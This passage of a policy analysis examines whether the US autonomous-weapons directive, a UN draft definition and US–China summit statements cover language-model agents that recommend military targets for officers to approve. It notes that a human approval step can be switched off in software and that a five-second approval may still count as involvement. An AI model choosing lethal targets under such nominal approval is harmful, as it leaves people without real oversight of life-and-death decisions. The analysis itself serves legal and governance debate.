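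Both the US directive and the UN text are about weapons, so the directive doesn't apply to an agent that drafts campaign plans or recommends targets for people to approve. Many agents that a headquarters would want to give months of memory therefore fall outside the rules on changed weapons and on how long an engagement may last. The Pentagon's AI testing manual, as issued in 2024, doesn't cover agents built on language models either.

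The UN definition is less clear about borderline cases. Under the September report, weapons and other components "operating together" count as a lethal autonomous weapon if the combination can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. An agent that sends its list to an officer seems to fall outside the definition, because it can't attack anything until the officer acts.

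However, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery wouldn't have counted under that wording, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could cover looser networks, in which a sensor finds a target, an analysis program processes the data, and a weapon uses the result. The combination of components may also change from one attack to the next. In Sari's view, components that are neither weapons nor means of warfare might then need a legal review simply because they may contribute to an autonomous attack. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

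The chair also said, in the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. If an agent is connected to a weapon through an approval step that someone can switch off in software, the two together would be able to attack without a person. They would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon, even if officers always left the step on.

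It is unclear how the definition applies when an agent chooses the targets and an officer signs the list. The definition distinguishes between a category of targets, within which the weapon itself picks what to attack, and a specific group of targets. The chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". If an officer approves 50 vehicles that an agent picked, it is debatable whether the officer determined the group. A state that thinks the officer did could send a weapon against the list and argue that people had chosen the targets. Davidovic's argument about approval supports the view that the officer did not.

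Statements after the November 2026 talks in Shenzhen between Presidents Trump and Xi are broad enough to cover agents that advise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

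Taken literally, China's wording would rule out a vehicle that spends ten days out of contact, but it would rule out very little if setting the mission beforehand counts as control. Bessent's wording covers an agent that recommends targets at a headquarters, but it doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, so an officer who approves the agent's list after five seconds would still count as involved in the decision.
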